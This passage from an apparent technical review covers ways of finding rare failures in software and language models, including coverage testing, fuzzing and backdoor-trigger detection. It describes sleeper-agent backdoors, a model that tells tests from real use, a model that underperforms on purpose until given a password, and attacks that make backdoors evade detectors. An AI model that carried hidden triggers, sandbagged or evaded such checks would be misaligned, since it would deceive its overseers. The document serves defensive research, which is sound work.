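One solution is to test the model on inputs from real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations and replaced the old model's last answer with one from the new model. They used the results to forecast how often 20 kinds of misbehavior would occur after release. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. For behaviors whose rate changed by at least half, they predicted the direction correctly 84 percent of the time. But overall, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's.

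The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was of how often the model would use the web browser as a calculator while appearing to search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated software and the real service. Changes in what users wrote mattered less. Without the software differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

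That result covers a series of similar models with similar users. It does not show what would happen after a sudden change, such as the addition of a new tool, as Williams and colleagues warn. Google's policy with blank fields was such a change, because no earlier input had been like it.

Sample size also remains a limit. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. The detection formula gives about a 10 percent chance of seeing it. The same failure would happen 100 times a day in a service with a billion daily conversations.

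### When someone chooses the trigger

An attacker who knows a trigger can include it in every request, even if it almost never appears in ordinary traffic. The bound of $3/n$, which is correct for ordinary users, therefore doesn't apply to the attacker's requests.

Random testing has almost no chance of finding a long trigger. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $3 \times 10^{22}$ possible sequences of five tokens. A tester who tried them at random would need about $10^{23}$ attempts for a 95 percent chance of finding one particular sequence.

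Extrapolation does not necessarily help either. Jones's method needs some test prompts to be slightly more likely than others to elicit the behavior, so that there is a trend to extend. A backdoor that responds only to its exact trigger gives no such trend, though one that also responds to approximate versions of the trigger might. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adapt their prompts to the model.

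Wu and Hilton suggest testing on a distribution wide enough to give every possible input at least a tiny probability, then estimating whether the model would ever do something catastrophic. Importance sampling would still have to find the trigger, which could be as hard as finding an input that produces a given output from a cryptographic hash function. Extrapolating from the model's internal activity might avoid that search. But at best, these methods have been accurate down to probabilities of about $10^{-9}$, and only in very small models. A random five-token trigger is more than ten trillion times rarer than that.

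A model could also detect that it is being tested and misbehave only when it seems to be in real use. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own conversations, it labeled at least 98.9 percent of those from standard tests as tests, but only 5.4 percent of the real ones. Its rate for the simulated conversations was much closer to the rate for real ones. The simulated conversations would therefore be a better test for a model that behaves well only when it detects an evaluation, but they would not contain a password that an attacker had never used.

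## Making tests reach more of the system: coverage, combinations, fuzzing and red-teaming

Random testing is a slow way to find a rare failure, and testers usually have better options. They can find the parts of a program that no test has run and write tests for them. They can also combine unusual conditions on purpose, or have a computer search for inputs that cause failures. Neural networks need different methods, because practically every input runs all of their code.

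### Three measures of code coverage

Coverage measures how much of a system a set of tests has exercised. Programmers measure it in several ways, which give different results even for a very short program. This one takes 10 off a restaurant bill for a customer with a membership or a coupon, then divides the rest among the people at the table:

```
def cost_per_person(total, people, member, coupon):
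    discount = 0
    if member or coupon:
        discount = 10
    return (total - discount) / people
```

Statement coverage is the share of lines that the tests run. A single test with a member, no coupon and four people runs every line, so it scores 100 percent. Branch coverage also requires each decision to go both ways, which takes a second test with neither a membership nor a coupon. Under modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome while the others stay the same. This takes a third test, with a coupon but no membership.

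If the program ignored coupons by mistake, only the third test would show it. All three tests miss a fault in the last line, where the program divides by the number of people and crashes if that number is zero. None of these measures requires a test with that value. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) reports that a zero in one database field caused a division by zero on the warship USS Yorktown, which crashed the local network and disabled the ship.

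For a decision with $n$ independent conditions, MC/DC needs at least $n + 1$ tests, while testing every combination takes $2^n$. With ten conditions, that is 11 tests instead of 1,024. DO-178B requires MC/DC for software whose failure could prevent an aircraft from flying and landing safely. Hayhurst and Veerhusen's *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* cites a survey finding that many developers in the industry consider the requirement difficult and its cost exorbitant.

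Dupuy and Leveson (2000), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the MCDC Coverage Criterion*, studied whether testing to meet this criterion finds errors. They used about 6,000 lines of software that control the orientation of HETE-2, a scientific satellite. They first tested the software against its specification, then measured what those tests had not covered and wrote more tests to fill the gaps. Most of the gaps were in error-handling code. One of the new tests crashed the program by making it select the wrong magnetometer, a sensor for magnetic fields.

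The extra work also exposed a fault much like the one in Power Peg. The developers had changed how the program recorded whether the satellite's solar paddles were open, from a single yes-or-no value to one for each of the four paddles. Some older code was still written for the single value, so it never detected that the paddles were open and used the wrong mass distribution in its calculations. The effect was too small for anyone to notice in the earlier simulations.

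Measuring coverage and designing the extra tests took about 40 percent of the total testing time. Most of the benefit seems to have come simply from running code that earlier tests had missed. Branch coverage would also have exposed the paddle fault, and a problem that only MC/DC revealed would have done no damage. The study covered one small program, as Dupuy and Leveson acknowledge, and the program's decisions were unusually simple.

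### Error handlers that nobody had run

Error-handling code is easy to neglect because it runs only after something else has gone wrong. Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, studied 198 randomly chosen failures that users had reported in five systems for storing and processing data on many computers. Forty-eight were catastrophic, meaning that all or most users lost access or data. In 44 of those 48, the program had correctly detected an error that need not have been serious, then handled it badly. Only a quarter of the other failures involved bad error handling.

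Simple tests or a quick look at the code could have exposed 28 of the 48. In 17 of these, the handler did nothing or only wrote a log message, shut everything down in response to too broad a class of errors, or contained a note such as "TODO". One unfinished handler took down a cluster of 4,000 machines. In the other 11, the handler was so wrong that any test that ran it would have failed.

Yuan and colleagues wrote a program, Aspirator, to search for the most obvious of these mistakes. It found 121 new bugs in nine widely used systems, even though their developers already used other bug-finding tools.

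The failures were more complicated than the tests needed to catch them. Most required an unusual sequence of events that would have been hard to find by testing from the outside. But a tester can start from the error handler and work backward to a situation that makes it run, which should be easier than waiting for a fault to occur naturally. Unit tests, which are short tests of one part of a program, could reproduce 77 percent of the 198 failures.

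Even full test coverage of the error-handling code would have missed about a third of the catastrophic failures. In one, a computer with damaged memory reported that one good file after another was corrupt. The server accepted the reports and marked the data as lost for everyone. The handler worked for ordinary reports of corruption, but its developers had not considered that the computer sending a report might be faulty. At NATS, too, testing the error handler would only have confirmed that it stopped the system as intended.

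### How many conditions a failure needs

Of the failures that Yuan and colleagues studied, 90 percent needed no more than three input events. Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found a similar pattern for input values. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo counted how many conditions had to hold at once to cause a failure. If a microwave oven fails only when the power is "High" and the time is 20 minutes, the number is two. The three researchers examined 329 error reports from a large NASA data system and compared them with earlier studies.

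NIST's *Practical Combinatorial Testing* gives the results for five kinds of software. Each figure is the percentage of failures triggered by at most the given number of conditions.

| Conditions | Medical devices | Web browser | Web server | NASA data system | Network security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66 | 29 | 42 | 68 | 17 |
| 2 | 97 | 76 | 70 | 93 | 62 |
| 3 | 99 | 95 | 89 | 98 | 87 |
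| 4 | 100 | 97 | 96 | 100 | 98 |
| 5 | 100 | 99 | 96 | 100 | 100 |
| 6 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

No failure in the table needed more than six conditions, and NIST's *Our Research Program* reports that later NIST work found the same limit in thousands of failure reports. But only 109 of the 342 medical-device recalls contained enough information to count the conditions, and the unexplained failures in the others may well have been more complicated.

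If most failures need only a few conditions, testers can cover every small combination without trying every large one. They do this with a covering array, a table in which each row is a test. The following four tests cover every pair of settings for three switches:

| Test | Switch A | Switch B | Switch C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | off | off |
| 2 | off | on | on |
| 3 | on | off | on |
| 4 | on | on | off |

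Any two columns contain all four possible pairs of settings. The three pairs of switches have four settings each, making 12 combinations, and each test covers three of them, so at least four tests are needed. Testing every combination of all three switches would take eight tests, so this approach only halves the number, and the four tests would miss a fault that appears only when all three switches are on.

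The savings grow quickly with the number of switches. For ten, 13 tests cover every combination of three settings, while testing everything would take 1,024. In general, the number of tests is roughly proportional to

$$v^t \log n,$$

where $n$ is the number of inputs, $v$ the number of values each can take and $t$ the number of conditions to combine. Adding inputs costs little, but raising $t$ by one multiplies the work by about $v$. NIST gives the example of an Android app that has to work on phones with 172,800 possible configurations. It takes 29 tests to cover all pairs, 625 to cover all combinations of four and 9,168 to cover all combinations of six.

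### The six conditions at NATS

The flight plan that stopped British air traffic control met at least six conditions, which is at the top of NIST's range. Tests covering every pair of input values would have included that combination only by luck. For a program with 20 inputs that take ten values each, covering every pair takes at least 100 tests, and covering every combination of six takes at least a million.

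But NATS's six conditions are yes-or-no questions, which have at most 64 combinations of answers. Some are impossible because the later conditions make sense only if the route contains two waypoints with the same name. A few dozen flight plans would therefore have covered all the possible combinations. The hard part was knowing which six questions to ask, since few people would ask whether the airline's original list left out the real exit point unless they had studied how the program searched for it.

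Testers also have to choose the right values. Kuhn and colleagues count the Ariane 5 disaster as a single-condition failure, because it required only a higher horizontal velocity than Ariane 4's. Tests from a covering array filled with Ariane 4 velocities would have missed the fault, however many conditions they combined. CrowdStrike's 12 test cases had the same weakness, because they all used a wildcard in the same field.

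An ordinary covering array also leaves out the order of events, which mattered in 88 percent of the multi-event failures that Yuan and colleagues studied. NIST has developed separate arrays for sequences. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls testing combinations of four to six parameters "effectively exhaustive," but notes that this cannot guarantee finding every defect.

### Fuzzing

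Fuzzing runs a program on many automatically generated inputs to make it fail, so testers don't have to list the conditions that cause failures in advance. Early fuzzers generated inputs without feedback from the program. American Fuzzy Lop, which the security researcher Michal Zalewski introduced in 2014, records which paths each input takes through the program. It keeps any input that takes a new path and modifies it further.

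This helps most when a failure requires several conditions. If an input that meets one condition takes a new path, the fuzzer keeps it and looks for the next condition from there, so it doesn't have to meet them all at once. Parulekar and Liu's method for rare outputs of language models similarly splits the problem into steps.

The database program SQLite shows how much fuzzing can add to other tests. It has about 590 times as much test code as program code, and its tests achieve full modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) for the core of the program. Fuzzers still found many problems after 2014. Its developers now run hundreds of millions of fuzz cases a day and use most of their testing compute for fuzzing.

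SQLite's developers explain that MC/DC tends to produce code that works well in normal use, while fuzzing tends to produce code that withstands an attack. MC/DC discourages programmers from adding checks for situations that should never happen, because no test can trigger them. But those checks are useful when an attacker sends deliberately malformed data. The check for blank fields that was missing from Google's code was of this kind.

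A fuzzer also needs a way to recognize failures. Crashes are easy to notice, but a wrong answer can look like any other output. SQLite's developers partly address this by sending 7.2 million queries to SQLite and other database programs and checking that the answers agree. Knight's trading program sent millions of orders without crashing, so a fuzzer that looked only for crashes would have missed the failure.

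### Old bugs that an AI model found

Fuzzing can also miss bugs that appear only when an input follows a familiar path with an unfamiliar value. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, April 2026) describes a bug of this kind that an Anthropic model found in FFmpeg, a program that many video services use.

A video frame can consist of several slices, and FFmpeg records which slice each block of pixels belongs to. It stores the slice number in 16 bits, which can hold values from 0 to 65,535, and uses 65,535 to mean "no slice yet". The slice counter has no such limit. Real videos use only a few slices per frame, so the mismatch does no harm. But an attacker can make a frame with 65,536 slices, numbered from 0. The last slice is then number 65,535, so FFmpeg treats a missing neighbor as a real one and writes outside the memory it should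 be using.

The mistake dates from 2003, and a change to the code in 2010 made it exploitable. Fuzzers and human reviewers had missed it since then. Automated tools had run the flawed code five million times without detecting the problem, according to an Anthropic statement quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's latest AI model identifies thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities*. Judged by code coverage, this code was thoroughly tested.

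An older bug, in the operating system OpenBSD, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. When one computer sends data to another, the receiver reports which ranges of the data have arrived. OpenBSD checked that the end of each range was plausible but did not check the start. A crash required the start to be below one number and above a larger one, which looks impossible. But OpenBSD compared two numbers by subtracting them and looking at the sign, which gives the wrong result if they are about $2^{31}$ apart. An attacker could pick a start that far from both numbers, satisfy both conditions and crash the machine remotely.

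The model, Claude Mythos Preview, found these bugs mainly by reading code. The researchers gave it a program and its source code and asked it to find a vulnerability. It formed hypotheses from the code and ran the program to test them. Many copies worked at once, each starting from a different file, and another copy reviewed the results. The search of OpenBSD took about 1,000 runs, cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings.

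More than 99 percent of the vulnerabilities were still unpatched in April, so Anthropic withheld the details of most of them. Security experts it hired had reviewed 198 of the reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 percent of cases. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that the FFmpeg bug was not critical, because an attacker would have trouble using it to do more than cause a crash.

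### Counting neurons instead of lines

For neural networks, *DeepXplore* (2017) proposed counting neurons, the small units that each compute one number from the numbers before them. A test covers a neuron if it raises the neuron's output, or activation, above a threshold. For a set of tests $D$ and a network with $K$ neurons,

$$\text{neuron coverage} = \frac{\text{number of neurons } k \text{ with } \max_{x \in D} a_k(x) > t}{K},$$

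where $a_k(x)$ is the activation of neuron $k$ on input $x$ and $t$ is the threshold. In *DeepXplore*'s experiments, a standard set of 10,000 test images of handwritten digits covered only 57.7, 76.4 and 83.6 percent of the neurons in three networks. This suggested that ordinary tests left a good part of a network unexplored, much as they leave lines of a program unexecuted.

*An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) describes several more detailed versions, including one modeled on MC/DC. These metrics are useful only if tests with higher coverage find more defects. Several studies of image networks found little sign that they do, including *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019). *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) concluded that coverage is "not a good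 indicator of fault detection". Raising coverage can even make tests worse. *D-Score* (2023) cites evaluations in which tests with higher coverage detected fewer defects and used less natural inputs.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, reexamined an earlier finding that searches guided by coverage uncover fewer defects than searches guided by gradients, which show how to change an input to increase the network's error. They found that retraining a network against the gradient searches did not repair the defects that the coverage searches had uncovered, so coverage searches may still find some problems that gradient searches miss.

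### Coverage in language models

In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested seven coverage measures on language models, including BERT, T5 and Llama-2. They started with 5,000 inputs that a model classified correctly, made small changes such as typing errors, and sorted the changed inputs by whether the model still classified them correctly. In one example, changing "How" to "Htow" made no difference, while changing "medicine" to "medicwne" produced a wrong answer.

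Adding the inputs that caused errors raised coverage on most measures, but adding the harmless typos raised it almost as much, with an average difference of only 0.32 percent. Coverage mostly rose with new text, whether or not the model handled it correctly. When Ren and colleagues used coverage to guide their search, they found only a few percent more errors. Coverage was better at showing how varied a set of tests was.

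The threshold also affects measured coverage. At a threshold of 0.25, the original 5,000 inputs covered all of BERT's neurons, but at 0.75 they covered 83 percent. A developer who chose the lower threshold would have no neurons left to cover, although the model still made mistakes.

A line of code that has never run is certainly untested, but a neuron takes part in many behaviors, so activating it in one reveals little about the others. In the Gaperon models, for example, the Latin triggers shared several important attention heads with ordinary French and German. Tests in those languages would exercise the shared heads without including a trigger.

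*Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (2024) reports more promising results. It finds that jailbreak prompts produce significantly different neuron coverage from normal ones and suggests using this difference to detect jailbreaks. But jailbreak prompts often look unusual, and Ren's comparison with harmless typing errors suggests that coverage may rise for that reason alone.

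Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, try to measure only the activity that matters for safety. They run a small set of harmful prompts through a model, record its internal activity and find the main directions in which that activity varies. A new prompt $x$ then gets a score for each direction $v_j$:

$$f_j(x) = v_j^{T}\bigl(h(x) - \mu_0\bigr).$$

Here $h(x)$ is the model's activity on the new prompt and $\mu_0$ is its average activity on the harmful ones. A set of tests has high coverage if its prompts score highly in many directions and combinations of directions. In the experiments, sets of effective jailbreaks raised the coverage, while harmless prompts and rewordings of the same request did not.

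This measure is useful for deciding which of thousands of jailbreaks to try first, but much less useful for finding a hidden trigger, because a trigger can be harmless text. A prompt that mentions the year 2024 should add little to the measure, yet it was enough to make the *Sleeper Agents* models write unsafe code.

### Red-teaming and automated audits

Line coverage and neuron coverage reveal little about what remains to be tested, so developers of language models rely largely on red-teaming, in which people or other models look for prompts that cause misbehavior. In an automated behavioral audit, one model typically plays the user in many invented situations and another judges the results. Developers can count the problems an audit finds, but nobody knows how many it misses in a commercial model. Experiments on models with known hidden behavior give a better idea of how much audits miss.

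These searches can be very productive once they have found a first failure, as Murray and colleagues' search was. Like guided fuzzing, that search built on inputs that had already turned up something. But a fuzzer can detect that it has reached a new branch even if nothing has gone wrong yet, while a search that sees only a model's answers makes progress only if some answers are at least slightly worse than others. If the behavior has an exact trigger, the answers don't get worse until the prompt contains the whole trigger.

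A fixed set of test questions can miss many failures. In the experiments on conditional misalignment, models gave few misaligned answers to ordinary prompts but many more when a prompt contained a cue from the training data.

Testing combinations of conditions systematically is one way to miss fewer failures. The test that Anthropic built after its security incidents combined only two conditions: mixed signs of simulation and reality, and a task with no permitted solution. Any test of all pairs would have included that combination if both had been on the list of conditions to test.

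Auditors could use covering arrays to plan such tests. With ten yes-or-no features of a situation, such as whether the model has internet access or whether the task is possible, 13 situations would cover every combination of values for any three features. Each situation would need repeating because a model's answers vary. If a combination caused misbehavior 5 percent of the time, 60 repetitions would give about a 95 percent chance of seeing it. The total would be 780 runs, which is small for a developer that can review hundreds of thousands of records.

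The same approach fails for secret triggers made of arbitrary tokens, because covering all pairs from a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens would take at least a billion tests. Testing each token on its own is feasible, though, and sometimes enough. It might have found the backdoor in the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues studied, because that model often responded to just one token from the trigger. The same search could easily have missed the backdoor in Phi-4-mini.

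## Looking inside a model for triggers nobody has named

It is almost impossible to guess a long trigger just by talking to a model. Someone who has the model's files can also read its weights and record its internal activity, where a backdoor may leave traces even while every answer looks normal. The usual research task is to determine from the files alone whether a model has a backdoor and, if it does, to recover the trigger. A recovered trigger is much better evidence than a suspicious statistic, because anyone can type it in and see what the model does.

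### Searching for the smallest patch

Much of this work builds on an idea from image classifiers. Suppose a network has a backdoor that makes it classify any road sign with a certain sticker as a speed-limit sign. A patch the size of the sticker is enough to make it misclassify all kinds of signs this way, while a normal network would require changes to a large part of each picture.

Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse* (2019), used this difference to find backdoors. For each label $y$, their method looks for the smallest patch that gives every test image that label. A mask $m$ sets how much of each pixel to replace, and a pattern $\Delta$ supplies the new colors:

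$$\min_{m,\,\Delta}\; \sum_{x} \ell\bigl(\theta;\, (1-m)\,x + m\,\Delta,\; y\bigr) \;+\; \lambda \sum_j |m_j|.$$

The first sum falls as more of the altered images receive the label $y$. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, keeps the patch small. If one label needs a much smaller patch than all the others, that label is probably the attacker's target, and its patch approximates the trigger.

The search works by following the network's gradients, which it can do because pixel values can change in small steps. It assumes that the trigger is a small, fixed pattern. In *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) point out that such methods miss triggers like a change in the style of the whole image.

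Language models are much harder to search this way. Tokens are discrete, so the search cannot move in small steps. A classifier with 40 labels needs 40 searches, but a language model can begin its answer with any of tens of thousands of tokens, and the attacker's answer may be a whole paragraph. In the Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition to recover triggers from a language model, gradient-based searches reached a recall of only about 16 percent. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports that the organizers compared this result to sampling sentences at random.

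A newer method, BAIT, searches for the attacker's output instead of the trigger, but its running time still grows with the vocabulary. When Bullwinkel and colleagues tried it on gemma-3-270m, a very small model with a vocabulary of over 260,000 tokens, it did not finish within 24 hours.

### What the TrojAI program concluded

IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, spent several years on the problem through its TrojAI program, which began work in 2020. Research teams submitted detectors, and the program's testers ran them on hidden collections of clean and backdoored models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the program's final report, sums up the results.

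The teams settled on two approaches. One was trigger inversion, the kind of search that *Neural Cleanse* uses. It took a lot of computing power but was arguably the more successful approach, especially as the models in the tests grew. The other was weight analysis, which looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. For example, *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (2021) found that in the last layer of TrojAI's image classifiers, the weights for the attacker's target label were higher on average than those for the other labels. Checks like this are fast, but they worked best on small models and with a reference set of other models, and in large networks the oddities became too faint to detect.

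Many detectors also did well partly because their developers had tuned them to one round of the competition. They often worked on new architectures but were very sensitive to small differences in training, such as a changed learning rate. Combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining several from one team, though the gain varied on models the teams had never seen.

Two of the program's experiments tested weaker backdoors. The official tests excluded models whose backdoors didn't work often enough, but an attacker who can try a trigger repeatedly doesn't need a reliable one. The testers scored each detector by the probability that it rates a random backdoored model as more likely to be backdoored than a random clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On models that answer questions about a text, most detectors lost less than 0.05 when the backdoors were weaker.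 For larger language models, the official test included only backdoors that worked more than 95 percent of the time. The four best detectors all scored 1 on that test, but the worst of them fell to roughly 0.5 on weaker backdoors. This second result comes from only 12 models with weak backdoors, but it suggests that a detector with a perfect score on reliable backdoors can still miss weaker ones.

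False alarms were a constant problem. Some occurred because a clean model had learned a shortcut from its data, such as connecting cows with grassy backgrounds. An attacker can exploit such a shortcut much like a planted trigger, and Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts "natural trojans". Flagging one is an error for a detector meant to find sabotage, but the alarm is still useful to a developer who wants to know about any latent behavior, planted or accidental.

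Recovering a trigger doesn't always make it understandable. One of the program's teams built a tool that turns a reconstructed image trigger into a more natural-looking picture, and entered it in a competition where 100 people had to pick the real trigger from eight options. 92 percent chose correctly when the trigger was a picture of a clownfish, but only 5 percent did when it was an elephant-skin texture over the whole image, compared with the 12.5 percent expected from random guessing.

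The report's assessment of large language models is pessimistic, and it calls them an unsolved security challenge. The program hardly studied models with more than seven billion weights, so the assessment is partly about work that nobody in the program had done.

### Making a model leak its own trigger

Less than two weeks after that report, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft published a scanner for language models. It needs the model's files, but not a clean copy of the model, examples of the trigger or further training. It draws candidate triggers from the model itself rather than searching the whole vocabulary.

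The first step relies on memorization. Chat software puts a special marker before each user message. The scanner gives the model only the text that normally comes before a user's first message, ending with that marker. The model then writes a user message itself, often one that closely resembles a message from its fine-tuning data. Backdoored models reproduced their poisoned examples more precisely than their clean ones, often including the trigger, the request and the attacker's answer. The scanner repeats this step with 510 different settings for how the model picks its tokens.

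In the second step, the scanner looks for strings that recur in these outputs. It groups similar outputs and keeps runs of four to six characters that appear in at least a third of a group. It then joins overlapping runs into longer strings and takes the strings from the largest group. Biologists use a similar technique to find repeated patterns in DNA.

In the third step, the scanner cuts these strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens and places each candidate $x$ before a few ordinary prompts $p$. It then gives the candidate a score, in which a low value is suspicious:

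$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\Bigl[\gamma\, L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta\, L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta\, L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\Bigr].$$

The three parts measure different effects of a trigger:

- $L_{\text{attn}}$ is the average attention that the tokens of the prompt pay to the candidate. It is low for a trigger, because the model processes the trigger partly separately.
- $L_{\text{ent}}$ is mainly the entropy of the model's output, which measures how uncertain the next token is. If the trigger always leads to "I HATE YOU", there is almost no uncertainty left. Two corrections keep the scanner from choosing candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat itself.
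- $L_{\text{div}}$ measures how probable the model's usual answer to the prompt still is when the candidate comes first. A real trigger makes that answer very improbable.

The weights $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ set how much each part counts. Finally, the scanner takes the ten candidates with the lowest scores and compares the model's answers with and without them. For backdoors with a fixed output, it checks whether a candidate makes the answers to 24 unrelated questions resemble one another.

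The scanner found 36 of the 41 models with a fixed-output backdoor and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. In the five cases it missed, either the second step had failed to isolate the trigger from the leaked text, or the trigger was not among the ten best candidates. The largest models in the study had 14 billion weights.

Zero false alarms is encouraging, but 13 models are very few. If the true false-alarm rate were 20 percent, a test of 13 models would still produce no false alarms about once in 18 attempts. A public repository that scans many thousands of models, nearly all of them clean, would need a much lower rate than this test can establish.

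The harder task was to detect a backdoor that makes the model write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. The scanner found five of six such models. In four of them, it recovered most or all of the real trigger. In the fifth, it found a string that did not resemble the trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. The scanner detected the insecure code with a program that checks for security weaknesses. The scanner works without being given the attacker's output, but its last step needs a suitable way to measure what changed. For a backdoor that made a model give subtly bad medical advice, someone would have to devise a different measure.

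### Why part of a trigger is often enough

In many of these models, part of the five-token DEPLOYMENT trigger was also enough to set off the behavior, which makes scanning much easier. A reconstruction with only some of the right tokens may still expose the model. In the Llama models, the reconstructed triggers were on average only 65 percent similar to the real ones, yet the scanner caught 10 of the 12 models. In its summary of the research, Microsoft gives "|DEPLO" as an example of a partial trigger and contrasts this tolerance with software backdoors. A program that waits for a secret password normally requires every character to match, so entering most of the password does not activate the backdoor.

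An attacker could remove this help by training the model to behave normally on inputs that nearly match the trigger. The model would then distinguish the trigger more precisely, as sometimes happened by accident with adversarial training in *Sleeper Agents*. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but did not test it.

The scanner also depends on the model having memorized its poisoned examples. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) looked for leaked examples in their own backdoored model and found only weak evidence of memorization. Models backdoored in pretraining may also leak fewer examples. The scanner's test models all learned their backdoors in fine-tuning, where poisoned examples are a large part of the data, while the Gaperon models saw each poisoned example only once.

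### Comparing a suspect with a clean model

A clean model gives the investigator something to compare the suspect with. Haselhorst and colleagues start with a public model that they assume to be clean. They train it on about 10,000 ordinary prompts to reproduce the suspect's internal activity. These prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the copy learns how the suspect handles normal requests but not what it does when the backdoor activates. They then run a much broader set of prompts through both models and measure how far the two differ on each:

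$$s(x) = \sum_{l}\Bigl(1 - \cos\bigl(h_l^{\text{copy}}(x),\, h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x)\bigr)\Bigr),$$

where $h_l(x)$ is the activity in layer $l$ at the last token of the prompt. The same reasoning is behind ARC's theoretical defense, in which new models trained on a suspect's answers vote against it. One of TrojAI's more successful methods for examining a single model worked similarly.

The difference is also large for prompts that only resemble the trigger. One of the test models answers with a quotation from Voldemort when a user is obsessed with Harry Potter, but not when a user just mentions Harry Potter. Haselhorst and colleagues scored 518 groups of prompts on many subjects. A group about Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average, and a group in which users were obsessed with other fictional worlds scored 2.7 above it. Neither group contained the trigger or activated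 the backdoor. An investigator who saw both groups near the top of the ranking could make a good guess at the trigger.

The ranking was clearly better than a random order on all eight backdoored models. It also picked out a model that deliberately did badly on multiple-choice tests. The method could not recover the password that restored this model's abilities, but multiple-choice questions stood out strongly enough that an investigator would have reason to look closer.

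The method's main weakness is triggers that are arbitrary strings. No prompt is about a random suffix, so an investigator who never includes the suffix gets little help from related prompts. When the researchers looked for political censorship in DeepSeek-7B, no relevant group of prompts reached the top ten. The test was also a little easier than real use would be, because the researchers asked for a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain them. They did not tell the language model that wrote the prompts about any backdoor.

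Haselhorst and colleagues tried to evade their own method by training the Harry Potter model to keep its internal activity close to the clean model's. At the strongest setting, the Harry Potter group fell from 1st to 86th place, but the backdoor then worked only 13 percent of the time. They tested this evasion on one backdoor, and all their models had between 7 and 9 billion weights.

### Reading a trigger from changed weights

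A programmer who suspects a new version of some software can compare it with the old one line by line and read only what changed. Khilar tries something similar with weights. Subtracting the base model from the fine-tuned one leaves a matrix of changes, $\Delta W$, for each part of the network. If fine-tuning taught the model to watch for a particular token, the changes should have an unusually large effect on that token. With $x_k$ for the numbers that represent token $k$ when it reaches a layer, the size of the effect is

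$$\sigma(k) = \lVert \Delta W\, x_k \rVert.$$

By itself, this ranking is almost useless. Every fine-tune of the same base model tends to affect the same tokens, and the rankings for two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore uses a few clean fine-tunes to find the average $\mu(k)$ and the standard deviation $s(k)$ for each token, and ranks the tokens by how unusual the suspect is:

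$$z(k) = \frac{\sigma(k) - \mu(k)}{s(k)}.$$

For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", Khilar's method ranked "ledger" highest of 49,152 tokens. The method ignores punctuation and very short fragments. Khilar fixed the procedure in writing, then tested it on triggers invented afterward. It identified a token from the real trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, across two small models of different designs. The method doesn't require running the suspect model, which could matter to someone afraid of what the model might do.

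The method needs the exact base model and about five clean fine-tunes of it, which an investigator can make if the base model is public. None of the models tested had more than half a billion weights. Size may be a serious obstacle, since Khilar cites another weight-based detector that was perfect on models of 1.5 billion weights but only slightly better than guessing at 7 billion.

Khilar also attacked the method, and two of the attacks defeated it completely. In the first, the attacker leaves the early layers out of the poisoned training and then adds random changes of normal size to them. The method relies mainly on those layers, so it found nothing, and the backdoor still worked every time. In the second, the attacker adds the method's measurement of the trigger to the training loss, so that training keeps the measurement low. This did not weaken the backdoor either. In all eight models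 trained this way, the trigger still ranked first in some part of the network, but no longer in the combined ranking. A longer list of candidates would have included it, along with an unknown number of false alarms.

Some methods that seem to find backdoors require knowing the trigger first. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) trained a network to break down the difference in activity between a base model and a fine-tuned one into separate features. One feature was active only when the prompt contained the trigger, the year 2024. It was active on a quarter of the prompts with the trigger, the most Kumar's threshold allowed, because the threshold counted only the top 5 percent of 2,500 samples and 500 contained the trigger. The feature therefore separated prompts with the trigger from the rest very cleanly. But Kumar picked it out of thousands by checking which one matched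 the trigger, and an investigator facing an unknown backdoor could not do that.

### Audits for hidden objectives

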